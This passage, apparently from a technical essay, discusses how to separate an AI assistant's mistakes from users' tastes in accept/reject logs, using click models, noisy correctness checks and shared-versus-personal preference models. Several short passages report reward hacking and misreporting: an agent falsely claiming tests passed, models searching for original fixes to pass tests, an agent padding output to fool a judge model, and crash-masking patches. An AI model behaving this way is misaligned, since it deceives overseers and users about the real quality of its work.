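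In *Identifiability Matters*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when this kind of variation is enough. Their condition can be drawn as a graph with a dot for each position and a line between two dots if the same document, or one with the same features, has appeared at both. The logs determine relevance, up to a common scale, if and only if the lines connect all the dots. In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) extended the result to models that add a position score to a relevance score before converting the sum to a probability. They showed that similar documents at different positions can also provide approximate links if relevance varies smoothly with the features.

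Chen and colleagues also describe what happens without such links. If every result appears in a unique context, a model can rate every document as perfectly relevant and attribute all differences in clicks to the contexts. It then predicts clicks perfectly but has learned nothing about relevance. A model of an assistant's log could do the same if it had a separate *c* for each request, by setting *t* to 1 throughout and attributing every rejection to the difficulty of the request. Adding more detail about the context can therefore make *t* and *c* harder to separate, unless the amount of data grows with it.

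Even a fully connected log leaves the common scale open. Suppose the assistant does two kinds of task, each in two styles, and the acceptance rates are as follows:

| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Task 2 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

If correctness depends only on the task and taste only on the style, the assistant gets task 1 right 1.5 times as often as task 2, and the user wants style A twice as often as style B. But *c* could be 0.90 and 0.60 for the two tasks, with *t* at 0.80 and 0.40 for the two styles. Or *c* could be 0.72 and 0.48, with *t* at 1.00 and 0.50. Both sets of numbers reproduce all four rates exactly.

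A search engine can ignore the common scale because it only has to rank documents, but the company behind an assistant needs the scale to work out how many rejections come from mistakes and how many from taste. One reliable estimate of *c*, for either task, would determine all four numbers.

### When acceptance rates give the right ranking

If a company only wants to know which of two options a user prefers, it can compare their acceptance rates, as long as the assistant fails equally often at both. Suppose *c* is 0.8 for both loops and retry libraries, and the shop developer wants loops with probability 0.5 and libraries with probability 0.75. She accepts 40% of the loops and 60% of the libraries. Both rates are too low as estimates of her taste, but their order and ratio are correct.

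When an assistant fails more often at one style than another, acceptance rates can reverse the order of a user's preferences. Suppose she wants libraries with probability 0.9 and loops with probability 0.6. The assistant's loops work 90% of the time, but its library code works only half the time because it often calls the library wrongly. She then accepts 54% of the loops and 45% of the libraries. A program that ranked styles by acceptance would offer her more of the style she likes less. It would also collect fewer decisions about libraries, so it might be slow to detect any improvement in the assistant's library code.

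For two options A and B, where she prefers A, the reversal happens whenever

*c*(A) / *c*(B) < *t*(B) / *t*(A)

Here 0.5/0.9 is 0.56 and 0.6/0.9 is 0.67, so the order flips. If she only slightly prefers A, a small difference in failure rates is enough to flip it.

Some current methods for personal agents leave out correctness. *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) describes a method that learns which tool a user likes best from yes-or-no feedback and treats each answer as a sign of preference alone. That is reasonable if all the tools work equally well, and the paper's simulated users do judge only by preference. In a real log, though, a tool that kept crashing would look like one the user disliked.

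### Unread approvals, stray rejections and missed bugs

The product model leaves out third causes, which are common in practice. Suppose the user approves without judging the output with probability *u*, and rejects without judging it with probability *v*. Otherwise she decides as before. Then

P(accept) = *u* + (1 − *u* − *v*) × *ct*

The acceptance rate no longer determines even the product *ct*. If the rate is 0.60 and she judges everything, *ct* is 0.60. If she approves 20% unread and makes no stray rejections, *ct* is only 0.50. If she makes stray rejections 20% of the time and approves nothing unread, *ct* is 0.75. The lower limit of 0.60 for *c* also disappears, because a careless user might accept most of a poor assistant's work.

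Acceptances need weights too, because users approve some outputs without reading them. Suppose *c* = 0.8 and *u* = 0.2, with no stray rejections. Of 60 acceptances in 100 decisions, 20 are unread, and on average 4 of those are faulty. Only the other 40 acceptances are evidence of taste. Of the 40 rejected outputs, 24 were correct, so *t* is 40/(40 + 24), or 0.625. Someone who knew that *c* was 0.8 but assumed the user had read every approved output would estimate *t* as 0.75.

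Stray rejections change the weighting rule. Take *c* = 0.8 and *v* = 0.2, with no unread approvals. Of 40 rejections, 20 are stray, 16 are of faulty outputs that she judged, and 4 are of correct outputs that she judged and disliked. About 16 of the stray rejections are also of correct outputs, so half of all the rejected outputs were correct. But a rejection should count against taste only if the output was correct *and* she was judging it, so each rejection gets a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5. This raises the estimate of *t* from 0.75 to 0.94.

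A user may also miss a bug when she reads an output. Suppose she misses 40% of them. Of the 20 faulty outputs in the original example, she likes the style of 15 and accepts 6 of those by mistake. She rejects the other 9, along with the 5 whose style she dislikes. If a test later finds a bug in a rejected output, the probability that she disliked its style is 5/14, or 0.36, compared with 0.25 if she never missed a bug. Rejecting a faulty output is then weak evidence of her taste, because she may have missed the bug and rejected the output for its style.

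Agarwal, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, added errors of this sort to the click model, so that a user who looks at a result may click on it when it is irrelevant or skip it when it is relevant. The probability of each error depends on the result's position. Randomly reordering results is no longer enough to estimate these probabilities, so they used expectation-maximization (EM). In logs from Gmail and Google Drive searches, they found that most of the errors were clicks on irrelevant documents near the top of the list, while users usually recognised relevant documents even lower down. If people trust assistants in the same way, acceptances may need more correction than rejections. Developers have said in surveys that they approve actions without reading them, which supports this idea, but code takes longer to judge than search results,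 so the pattern of errors may differ.

Educational testing has a similar model. In the DINA model (short for "deterministic input, noisy output 'and' gate"), a student answers a question correctly if she has mastered every skill it requires. There are two exceptions. She may slip, which means that she answers wrongly despite having the skills, or she may guess correctly without them. Stray rejections correspond to slips and unread approvals to guesses. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, credit the model to a 2001 paper by Junker and Sijtsma, and prove that answers determine all of its parameters only if the test meets these conditions:

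- Each skill has at least one question that requires that skill and no other.
- At least three questions require each skill.
- After setting aside one single-skill question for each skill, no two skills belong to exactly the same remaining questions.

They illustrate the last condition with a test of ten questions and two skills. Two questions require one skill each, and the other eight require both. The students' answers were simulated with a 0.20 chance of guessing the first question correctly. With 200 students, estimates of 0.17 and 0.26 for that chance fit the answers equally well to four decimal places, given matching changes elsewhere in the model. With 100,000 students, estimates of 0.20 and 0.32 also fit equally well.

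A log of accepts and rejects fails the first condition because every decision depends on both correctness and taste. The comparison isn't exact, since a student has the same skills throughout a test, while each new output may be right or wrong. But it does suggest looking for evidence that depends on correctness alone or on taste alone.

### When correctness and taste are related

The last assumption to drop is independence. Suppose a perfect check shows that 80 of the 100 outputs were correct, and the user accepted 60 of those. If we again set aside third causes, she wants 75% of the correct outputs. But she rejected all 20 faulty ones, so the log doesn't show whether she would have wanted them if they had been correct. If she would have wanted all of them, *t* is 0.80 across all outputs. If she would have wanted none, it is 0.60. The independence assumption is that she would have wanted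 75% of them, the same share as for the correct outputs.

The difference matters when the assistant improves. If a new version fixes all 20 faulty outputs, she might accept anywhere from 60% to 80% of its work. The simple model's prediction of 75% is only one possibility in that range.

Correctness and taste can be related just because the log mixes different kinds of work. Suppose half of the requests are small fixes, with *c* = 0.95 and *t* = 0.90, and half are large redesigns, with *c* = 0.65 and *t* = 0.60. The averages are still 0.80 and 0.75, but she accepts 62% of the outputs instead of 60%, because the outputs she likes are also more likely to work. Analyzing small fixes and redesigns separately solves this problem, as long as the log records the type of each request.

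An adaptive system can also create a relationship between the possible causes of a decision. *A General Framework for Pairwise Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2022) does not assume that a document's relevance is independent of whether the user sees it, because personal search services move documents that suit the user to more visible positions. An assistant would do something similar if it offered a user's favourite style mainly on easy tasks. Hager and colleagues found that a system's earlier choices about what to show do not bias their models if the models describe users correctly, but can make the models' errors worse if they don't.

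*User Browsing Models* (Srikant, Basu and colleagues at Google, 2010) showed how a wrong assumption can lead to the wrong explanation for clicks. Earlier models assumed that an advertisement's relevance to a query was fixed. Under that assumption, if people who had clicked one advertisement were more likely to click another, it was taken to mean that they were looking at more of the page. Srikant and colleagues tested this on advertisements that users had almost certainly seen, because they had clicked on something further down. Clicks relative to the expected number were still about 2.7 times as high when the user had also clicked on something further up. Attention could not explain that difference. A more likely reason is that some people who search for a camera want to buy one and others only want to read about it, so the same advertisement is more relevant to some of them.

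They also found that one model could predict clicks better than another but estimate relevance worse. A company therefore can't confirm its estimates of *c* and *t* by showing that they predict future decisions well.

Economists have tried to estimate how two unobserved decisions are related instead of assuming they are independent. *Who presents and where?* (2020) studies research seminars, which take place only if a department invites a speaker and the speaker accepts. When there is no seminar, the data don't show whether the department didn't invite the speaker or the speaker declined. Following a 1980 model by Poirier, the study allows the unexplained parts of the two decisions to be correlated. It separates the decisions by assuming that the speaker's age affects whether the speaker accepts but not whether the department invites them. If departments do consider age, the estimates for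 each decision will be wrong. The study also notes that such estimates are weaker than those from data that record both decisions.

### Information that separates the two

The most direct solution is to observe one of the hidden facts. *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (2026) does this for search-like displays, using data that record whether the user examined an item as well as whether she clicked. An item without a click then belongs to one of two groups, those the user examined and those she did not. If someone records whether each of an assistant's outputs was correct, the decisions fall into three groups in the same way:

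| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Accepted | *ct* |
| Correct but rejected | *c*(1 − *t*) |
| Faulty and rejected | 1 − *c* |

Then *c* is the share of outputs that were correct, and *t* is the share of correct outputs that she accepted. This holds for the basic model, which assumes independence and no third causes.

Knowing only the overall rate of one cause also helps, because dividing the acceptance rate by *c* gives *t*. METR did something similar when it divided its maintainers' acceptance rates by 0.68. The same step appears in research on learning from incomplete labels, where some examples have a positive label and the rest have none. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) divides the probability that an example has a label by the share of positive examples that have one, which gives the probability that the example is positive if all positive examples are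 equally likely to be labeled.

If nobody knows that share, an assumption has to replace it. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains that labels may be scarce because there are few positive examples or because few of them got labels. One solution is to find a group in which every example is positive, so that any missing label there must be due to the labelling. For an assistant, the equivalent would be a kind of output that the user surely wants if it is correct, such as a fix for a misspelt word on the shop's front page. If there are no third causes, the acceptance rate for such fixes estimates *c*, but only for tasks of that kind.

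Other tasks require information beyond the decision itself. Checking a sample of outputs for correctness gives a direct estimate of *c*. Comparing users, tasks or model versions helps if only *c* or only *t* differs between them, although the comparison may still need a correctness check to fix the common scale. A user's edits and replies, and the record of an agent's steps, can show why the user made a particular decision.

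## Checking correctness separately

A company can often check whether an old proposal was correct without asking the user. It runs the project's tests on the logged output or pays an expert to read it, then compares the result with the user's decision.

### Crossing the check with the decision

The procedure has four steps:

1. Restore the project, its documents and the request as they stood on the day of the decision.
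2. Check every logged output, accepted or rejected, and hide the decision from anyone who reviews it. A reviewer who knows that the user rejected something will look harder for a fault.
3. Record a pass or a fail, or "unchecked" if the check can't settle the matter.
4. Count the decisions in four cells, and use each cell to update *c* and *t*.

Suppose that the check never makes a mistake. In the earlier example, with *c* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.75, 100 proposals fill the cells like this:

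| | Passed the check | Failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 60. For *c*, a success. For *t*, evidence that she wants this kind of output | 0. For *c*, a failure. For *t*, weak evidence until someone knows why she accepted |
| Rejected | 20. For *c*, a success. For *t*, evidence that she doesn't want it, unless a third cause explains the rejection | 20. For *c*, a failure. For *t*, almost nothing |

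The competence model needs only the column totals, and the preference model learns mostly from the outputs that passed.

When a user rejects a correct output, that is the best evidence of her taste, but she may also reject one for reasons unrelated to taste. For example, she may reject a fix that passes every test because a colleague has already fixed the fault. Peralta and colleagues found many rejections with such reasons, so the company should check the project's records before attributing a rejection to taste.

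The simple model predicts that no accepted output will fail the check, so each one that does means that the model or the check is wrong. The user may have approved the output unread, missed the fault, or seen it and planned to repair it. A system that learned from acceptances alone would count all of these outputs as successes and produce more like them. The number of accepted failures can also be used to estimate how often the user approves outputs without reading them. If she accepted 4 of 20 faulty outputs, and she catches every fault when she reads, then she approves about 20% of outputs unread.

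Public projects have many cases in this cell. In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) looked at agents' pull requests where the same developer had assigned the task and merged the result, a situation close to the shop developer's. Among developers with a smaller role in their project, 20.0% of these merges had failing automated checks and another 19.1% had no checks at all. For core developers, the figures were 16.5% and 11.2%. The published shares, including passes, add up to only about 80%, so some merges are unaccounted for. In one case, the agent wrongly reported that all tests were passing, and after several more attempts the developer merged the change with two checks still failing. A failed check doesn't always mean broken code, though, and Ehsani and colleagues found that most merged pull requests in their larger sample had few or no failing checks.

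### When the check makes mistakes

Now suppose that the check passes 95% of correct outputs and 20% of faulty ones, whatever the user thinks of their style. The same 100 proposals give these results:

| | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted (all correct) | 57 | 3 |
| Rejected, correct | 19 | 1 |
| Rejected, faulty | 4 | 16 |

Of the 23 rejected outputs that passed the check, 19 were correct, a probability of 0.83. Of the 17 that failed, 1 was correct, a probability of 0.06. Without the check, the company would know only that a rejected output was correct with probability 0.5.

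The weighting rule from the simple model counts the 23 rejections that passed as 19 and the 17 that failed as 1, for a total of 20. All 60 acceptances count in full, including the 3 that failed, because in this example she accepts only correct work. The estimate of *t* is 60/(60 + 20), or 0.75, which is the correct value.

A hard filter is simpler. It keeps the outputs that passed and throws away the rest, which leaves 57 acceptances and 23 rejections and an estimate of 0.71. The correct outputs it discards do no harm here beyond shrinking the sample, because the check fails liked and disliked ones equally often. The error comes from the 4 faulty outputs that passed, which the filter counts as dislikes. In general,

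hard-filter estimate = *t* × P(correct | passed)

The estimate therefore gets worse as the assistant makes more mistakes. If *c* is 0.5, the filter gives 0.62 for a true *t* of 0.75. That is still much better than counting every rejection, which would give 0.38.

The filter can be good enough for ranking styles. In the earlier example, acceptance rates wrongly put loops ahead of retry libraries. Filtering with this check gives estimates of 0.74 for libraries and 0.59 for loops, which restores the right order. Weighting is better when the exact value of *t* matters or when data are scarce. Discarding failed outputs can also harm an assistant that trains on the log.

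### Finding the check's error rates

Weighting requires more knowledge than filtering, because it uses *c* and the check's two error rates. If the error rates are known, *c* follows from the overall pass rate:

*c* = (pass rate − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20)

Here 80 of 100 outputs passed, so *c* is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. (The pass rate equals *c* only by coincidence, because 4 correct outputs failed and 4 faulty ones passed.)

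If she accepts only correct work, we can estimate the 95% from the log as the pass rate among accepted outputs, 57/60. But no cell gives the 20%, the share of faulty outputs that pass. If no faulty output passed, *c* would be 0.84 and *t* 0.71. If all 23 rejected outputs that passed were faulty, *c* would be 0.60 and *t* would be 1. The check has therefore narrowed the range for *c* from 0.60–1 to 0.60–0.84, and narrowing it further requires measuring how many faults the check misses.

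The cheapest way to do that is to have experts read a random sample of the rejected outputs that passed. The share they find correct is the weight for that group. The weight for the failed outputs comes from a smaller sample, reviewed the same way.

The competence model can also correct for a noisy check. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, adjust the reward so that the check's errors cancel out on average. With the error rates above, a pass would score about 1.07 and a fail about −0.27, so correct outputs would average 1 and faulty ones 0. Their second correction needs only the rate at which the check fails correct answers, and they found it more stable when the check was very noisy.

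### What each kind of check misses

| Check | Cost | Coverage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Low once somebody has written them | Behaviour that the tests exercise | Passing code that is wrong elsewhere, or failing correct code that works differently |
| Execution records | Low to moderate | Actions that leave a trace, such as a booking | Missing whatever left no trace |
| Fact lookup | Low to moderate | Claims that a reliable source can settle | Relying on an outdated source, or missing what the output left out |
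| A language model as judge | One or more model calls per output | Almost anything | Repeating the same misjudgement across many outputs |
| Experts | High | Almost anything | Disagreeing with each other, or judging by their own taste |

Tests can pass faulty code and fail correct code. METR's maintainers found functional faults in code that had passed, and *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) reports the same after a manual inspection of 212 commits. *Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (2026), which tests agents on crashes in an operating system's kernel, describes patches that stop a crash by returning early from the function without fixing its cause. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of its benchmark's checks that found 28 defects, at least 24 of which made correct work fail. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model.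 A company that trusted such a check would record the check's defects as the assistant's competence failures.

For agents that book, send or delete things, the best evidence is often the state of the system before and after they act. *Veritas* (2026) describes a tool in which a coding agent writes the checks. The coding agent must settle each requirement by comparing the two states if it can, and use the record of the tested agent's steps only for what the states can't show. A requirement without any evidence counts as unchecked. This last rule matters for the four-cell table, because an invented criterion would put an output in the wrong column.

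Checks need testing too. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, took action sequences known to be correct, altered some harmlessly and others in ways that made them wrong, and tested whether its verifier could tell the difference.

Judge models can assess almost any text, but their accuracy depends on the question. *Between the Commits* (2026) used two models to score an assistant's statements in coding sessions. The models' verdicts matched a person's for 98.2% of checkable facts and 93.3% of proposed fixes. The assistant was also wrong most often about fixes, with about 80% correct compared with 94% of facts. In *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026), models that judged patches in a single call, without running any code, were right 80–87% of the time, even with a correct patch for comparison, which is usually unavailable when judging an assistant's log.

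### Why a pass becomes less reliable as assistants improve

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen language model team, argues that a check should be practical to use at scale, faithful to what the user intended and hard to game. Most checks meet two of these criteria. Tests scale well and are fairly hard to game, but they cover little of what the user intended. Judge models scale well and are faithful, but a stronger model can exploit them. Expert review is faithful and hard to game, but too expensive to use at scale.

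Even judging whether tests match a request is difficult. The Qwen team built an agent that reads a task, explores the code and decides whether the tests fit the instructions. When the best version decided that they did, it was wrong about a quarter of the time. The team also found that training on test results taught a model to look for shortcuts. On average over three benchmarks, 28.6% of its attempts passed the tests after suspicious behaviour such as searching for the original fix. Penalising this behaviour during training cut the figure to 0.6%, and the share of attempts that passed without it rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

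Judge models have a similar weakness. An agent trained against an early version of the Gaia2 verifier learned to fill its actions with code-like text that overwhelmed the judge model, which then passed wrong answers. A company should therefore avoid evaluating its logs with the same check it used to train the assistant.

A judge's errors can change even if nobody has trained an agent against it. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three judge models assess patches by 35 coding agents on 250 issues and compared their verdicts with test results. All three judges' errors depended on which agent had written the patch, even for the same task and the same test result. The judges were more likely to accept a patch that failed the tests if a more capable agent had written it. Some of those patches may have been correct, since Li treats the tests as an imperfect reference and human review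 is still to come.

Using error rates measured on one version of an agent to correct a judge's results for the next can make comparisons between the two versions less accurate. When Li tried this, the average error in the comparison grew from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The correction divides by the judge's ability to tell good patches from bad, so a change in the judge's error rates has a larger effect when that ability is poor.

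The damage to an estimate of taste can be milder. Suppose the check in the example starts to pass 40% of faulty outputs instead of 20%, because the faults have become subtler. A rejected output that passes is now correct with probability 0.70, but a company using the old weights would still assume 0.83. Its estimate of *t* would fall from 0.75 to 0.72. Li recommends having people label a sample of current outputs, and the same advice applies to the weights.

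### Can several judges make up for one?

A judge model may miss the same kinds of faults that the assistant produces. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. If the check in the example passed 60% of the assistant's faulty outputs, a rejected output that passed would have only a 0.61 probability of being correct, and the hard filter would estimate *t* as 0.65.

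Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests, because they share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models carried about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and that varying the model family or the prompt did not remove the shared errors.

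Systematic errors in a correctness check are also worse than random ones for any system that learns from it. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites arithmetic experiments in which randomly passing wrong answers slowed a model's progress, while systematically passing them could make its training collapse. An assistant whose judge always misses one kind of bug would attribute every rejection for that bug to the user's taste.

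It is best to combine a judge with another kind of evidence. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) does this for cases where judges reject correct code. When a judge rejects a program and proposes a fix, the method runs both versions. If both pass the tests and give the same outputs on extra inputs, the method treats the fix as unnecessary and accepts the original program. Only a human reader or tests that someone else wrote are likely to help with faults that the judge misses.

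### Training on two separate rewards

*From Correctness to Preference* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PARPO (Personalized Anchor Reward-Decoupled Policy Optimization), a method for training an agent with separate rewards for correctness and preference. One reward covers general quality, such as whether the agent completed the task and followed a sound procedure, and the other covers how well the result suits a particular user.

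For each reward, PARPO computes an "advantage", which measures how much better an attempt did than a baseline. The general advantage compares an attempt with others at the same request. The personal one also uses an "anchor", a running average of the rewards that this user's results have earned, and divides by the user's usual spread. A score of 0.7 can then be good for a demanding user and ordinary for a generous one. The method adds the two:

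*A*(total) = *w*(base) × *A*(base) + *w*(pers) × *A*(pers)

Zhang and colleagues tested PARPO on ETAPP, a benchmark for personal assistants in which a judge model scores the results. With a small model of 4 billion parameters, the full system scored 0.771. It scored 0.720 without the general reward, 0.721 without the personal reward, and 0.725 without the anchors. In a blind comparison on 20 tasks, 15 human experts preferred its answers to those of three other systems, with the largest gain in relevance to the user.

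Both rewards clearly help, but the experiment is weak evidence that they measure separate things. Removing either reward lowered the personalisation score from 4.23 to about 3.75 and the procedure score from 3.84 to about 3.7. If the rewards measured separate things, removing the personal reward should mainly lower the personalisation score, and removing the general reward should mainly lower the procedure score.

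PARPO also adds its rewards, so a faulty result can still score well if it pleases the user. The simple model prevents this by multiplying *c* and *t*. And PARPO starts from separate scores for quality and preference, so it doesn't have to work out which of the two caused a rejection.

The Qwen team came closer to that problem with real logs. A judge model read 125,528 working sessions between engineers and a coding assistant, and recorded whether the user's reply was positive or negative and whether it was fair. The judge was supposed to mark an objection as unreasonable if the assistant had followed its instructions, but it marked only about 0.8% of negative replies that way. This figure doesn't show that objections based on taste are rare, because the judge saw only the conversation and may have sided with users whenever they explained what they wanted. The team used the labels to train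 the assistant and did not estimate individual users' preferences.

### Checks that encode somebody's taste

A correctness check can also enforce preferences. In one of Cynthia and colleagues' cases, an agent's change worked but failed an automatic formatting check, and the developer had to tidy the code before merging it. In Li's study of customer-service agents, one judge model reversed a nine-point gap between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's scoring ignored. The Qwen team found tests that required the output to reproduce the original author's spelling mistakes.

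This matters most if the check penalizes the same things the user dislikes. Suppose the check includes a style rule she agrees with, and so fails half of the correct outputs she dislikes. The hard filter then discards 10 of her 20 genuine dislikes, and its estimate of *t* rises to 0.80, above the true 0.75. The assistant also looks less competent than it is.

The company can limit the problem by recording which rule each failed output broke. Stated rules, such as a published formatting standard, count towards correctness, as they did for coding conventions. The preference model can use rules that exist only in a test or in a judge's habits.

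### Writing, design and other work without tests

Some parts of an email can be checked, such as the date of a meeting, the spelling of a name or a length limit in the request, but no test suite can settle whether the tone is right. Separating out the checkable parts leaves a smaller remainder that is mostly a matter of taste.

The Qwen team did this for web pages. It turned each of 671 tasks into a list of about 26 requirements. Of these requirements, 38% concerned function, 19% concerned content, and most of the rest concerned appearance, layout and ease of use. Judge models that scored pages with these lists ranked eight page-writing models in nearly the same order as people did, but they agreed with people on individual pairs of pages only 34–41% of the time. The four-cell table requires checking individual outputs, and a judge that ranks models well can still do this poorly.

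If nobody can check an output, a rejection keeps its earlier weight, which is 0.5 in the running example. Using this weight still requires an estimate of *c* for that kind of work. If experts can't agree on what counts as correct there, the difference between *c* and *t* may not be worth estimating.

### When the checked outputs are not typical

Outputs with tests are rarely a random sample. For example, small fixes have tests more often than large redesigns do. The Qwen team notes that researchers rewrite tasks to suit their verifiers and drop those that are hard to check automatically, so a published error rate may not apply to everyday requests.

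In the earlier case, the assistant gets 95% of small fixes right but only 65% of redesigns, and the user wants 60% of the correct redesigns, so she accepts 39% of all redesigns. A company that has checked only small fixes, and assumes *c* = 0.95 everywhere, would divide 0.39 by 0.95 and conclude that she wants only 41% of correct redesigns. It would attribute some rejections to her taste when the assistant's mistakes on hard tasks caused them.

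Experts can check what the tests don't cover by reviewing a few randomly chosen outputs from each kind of work. The sample should include accepted outputs as well as rejected ones. Reviewing only the rejected outputs would show how many of them were faulty but miss the faulty ones that the user accepted.

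## Comparing users, tasks and model versions

Correctness checks cost money, and some outputs can't be checked at all. But a company usually has many users, and comparing their decisions can help separate mistakes from tastes. Users tend to object to the same faults but have different tastes, so an output that nearly everyone rejects is probably faulty, while one that only a single user rejects probably just doesn't suit her taste.

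The simple model shows how strong this evidence can be. Suppose *n* users judge the same output, each wants it with probability *t* independently of the others, and all of them reject it. Then

P(faulty | *n* rejections) = (1 − *c*) / ((1 − *c*) + *c*(1 − *t*)^*n*)

With *c* = 0.8 and *t* = 0.75, the probability of a fault is 0.50 after one rejection, 0.80 after two and 0.94 after three.

A rejected output is less likely to be faulty if other users accepted it, although unread approvals weaken this evidence. If every user approves 20% of outputs without reading them, the probability that a rejected output is faulty is still 0.50. It drops to 0.20 if one other user accepted the same output, and to 0.06 if two did.

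Assistants rarely show the same output to two people. Only the shop developer saw her twenty lines, so the company has to compare outputs of the same kind, such as all retry code that uses a loop. This comparison can show that the assistant often gets such code wrong, but not whether her twenty lines contain a bug.

### Shared and personal effects

Statisticians would usually write the idea like this:

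log-odds of acceptance = *q*(kind of output) + *b*(user) + *w*(user) · *x*(output)

The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The shared effect *q* measures how acceptable this kind of output is to the average user, and *b* measures how readily this user accepts outputs in general. The list *x* describes the output's features, for example with a 1 if it uses a loop and a 0 if it doesn't. The weights *w* measure how much more or less this user likes each feature than the average user does.

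A few decisions give a poor estimate of a user's *w*. A hierarchical model treats each user as one draw from a population and pulls her estimate towards the population average, which is called shrinkage. Suppose that users on average want 75% of correct loops, and that the model gives this average the weight of 20 decisions, or 15 acceptances and 5 rejections. A user who has accepted 1 of 4 correct loops gets an estimate of (15 + 1)/(20 + 4), or 0.67, instead of 0.25. One who has accepted 25 of 100 gets (15 + 25)/(20 + 100), or 0.33. The model can learn the weight from the data. The more that users with many decisions differ from each other, the smaller the weight should be.

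If nobody can list the relevant features, a latent-factor model learns them from the decisions. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) scores an output for each user as a weighted sum of base functions that all users share:

*R*(user, output) = λ₁(user) φ₁(output) + … + λ_J(user) φ_J(output)

The functions φ come from all users' data, and only the weights λ are personal. A single score for all users would average out opposite tastes. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal answer and another who prefers a casual one. A shared model rates the two answers about equally, which suits neither user. Training a separate model for each user would avoid this. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) notes that separate models would in theory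 be the best option with enough data from each user, but few users supply that much.

We can't rely on one learned factor to represent competence and the rest taste. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) explains why. If the weights can be positive or negative, one can mix the factors into new ones and adjust every user's weights to match without changing any prediction. The data therefore determine each user's overall scores but not the individual factors.

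The shared effect *q* is also not the same as *c*. The personal weights measure differences from the average, so *q* includes anything that everybody likes or dislikes, as well as correctness.

### Two users of the same assistant

The product model makes comparisons easy to work out by hand. Two users judge comparable outputs, meaning the same mix of tasks and styles from the same version of the assistant. The first accepts 72% and the second 36%. If *c* is the same for both, it cancels:

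*t*(first) / *t*(second) = 0.72 / 0.36 = 2

The first user wants such outputs twice as often as the second, whatever *c* is. Because *t* can't be above 1, *c* must be at least 0.72.

| If *c* is | *t* of the first user | *t* of the second user | Share of the second user's rejections that were faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 44% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 31% |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 16% |
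| 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0% |

Judging by the second user's decisions alone, all of her rejections could have been of faulty work. The comparison shows that at most 44% of them could have been, and that she would reject at least half of the correct outputs. The first user's rejections remain as ambiguous as before.

Unread approvals change the result. If the first user approves 20% of outputs without reading them and the second reads everything, then *ct* for the first user is (0.72 − 0.20)/0.80 = 0.65. The ratio of their tastes then falls to 1.8, and the lower limit for *c* falls to 0.65.

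With more users, the highest acceptance rate sets the limit for *c*, but that rate may be high by luck. Suppose 100 users each make ten decisions and would all accept 60% in the long run. About five of them will accept nine or ten by chance, and a company that relied on the highest rate would conclude that the assistant almost never fails. Shrinking each user's rate towards the average before picking the highest makes this mistake less likely.

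### One user before and after an upgrade

A new model version offers the opposite comparison, in which the user stays the same and the assistant changes. Her acceptance rate rises from 45% to 67.5%. If her taste held still and the new version writes in the same style, *t* cancels:

*c*(new) / *c*(old) = 0.675 / 0.45 = 1.5

Competence rose by half. The old *c* must lie between 0.45 and 0.67, because a higher value would put the new one above 1.

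Experts can estimate the level by checking a sample. If they review 100 of the old version's outputs and find 60 correct, then *c* was about 0.60 and is now about 0.90, and *t* is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. A sample of 100 has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the old *c* could be from 0.50 to 0.67 and *t* from 0.68 to 0.90.

Upgrades often change an assistant's style too. Suppose *c* rose only from 0.60 to 0.75, but she also liked the new style better, so *t* rose from 0.75 to 0.90. Her acceptance rate would again go from 45% to 67.5%. Reviewing a sample from each version would show this, because the estimates of *c* would differ by a factor of 1.25 rather than 1.5.

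### When the comparison misleads

All five members of the shop's team reject working code that calls the network directly. The formula for repeated rejections would give a near-certain probability of a fault, because it assumes that users' tastes are independent, which isn't true within a team. Adding users from other teams helps, but it can't reveal a taste that everyone in the log shares.

People can strongly prefer longer answers, but this preference doesn't appear in every dataset. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated several models' answers to the same prompt. The sample has 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models. Longer answers earned about 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale for each standard deviation of length, more than for any other feature in the study. Part of this may reflect the models'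 competence, since a longer answer can contain more correct information, and raters did see longer answers as more factual. But in the Community Alignment dataset, which has different raters and answers, Eldagla and colleagues found that people preferred the answer with more words only 50.8% of the time.

The reverse mistake happens when only one user meets a fault. Suppose two users both have *t* = 0.8, but the assistant is right 90% of the time in the first user's programming language and only 45% of the time in the second's, which is rare. The first user then accepts 72% of the time and the second 36%, the same rates as in the example above. Comparing them would make the second user seem much harder to please, although their tastes are identical. Giving each language its own shared effect doesn't help if nobody else uses hers, so only a correctness check can show whether her low acceptance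 rate comes from the assistant's mistakes or her tastes.

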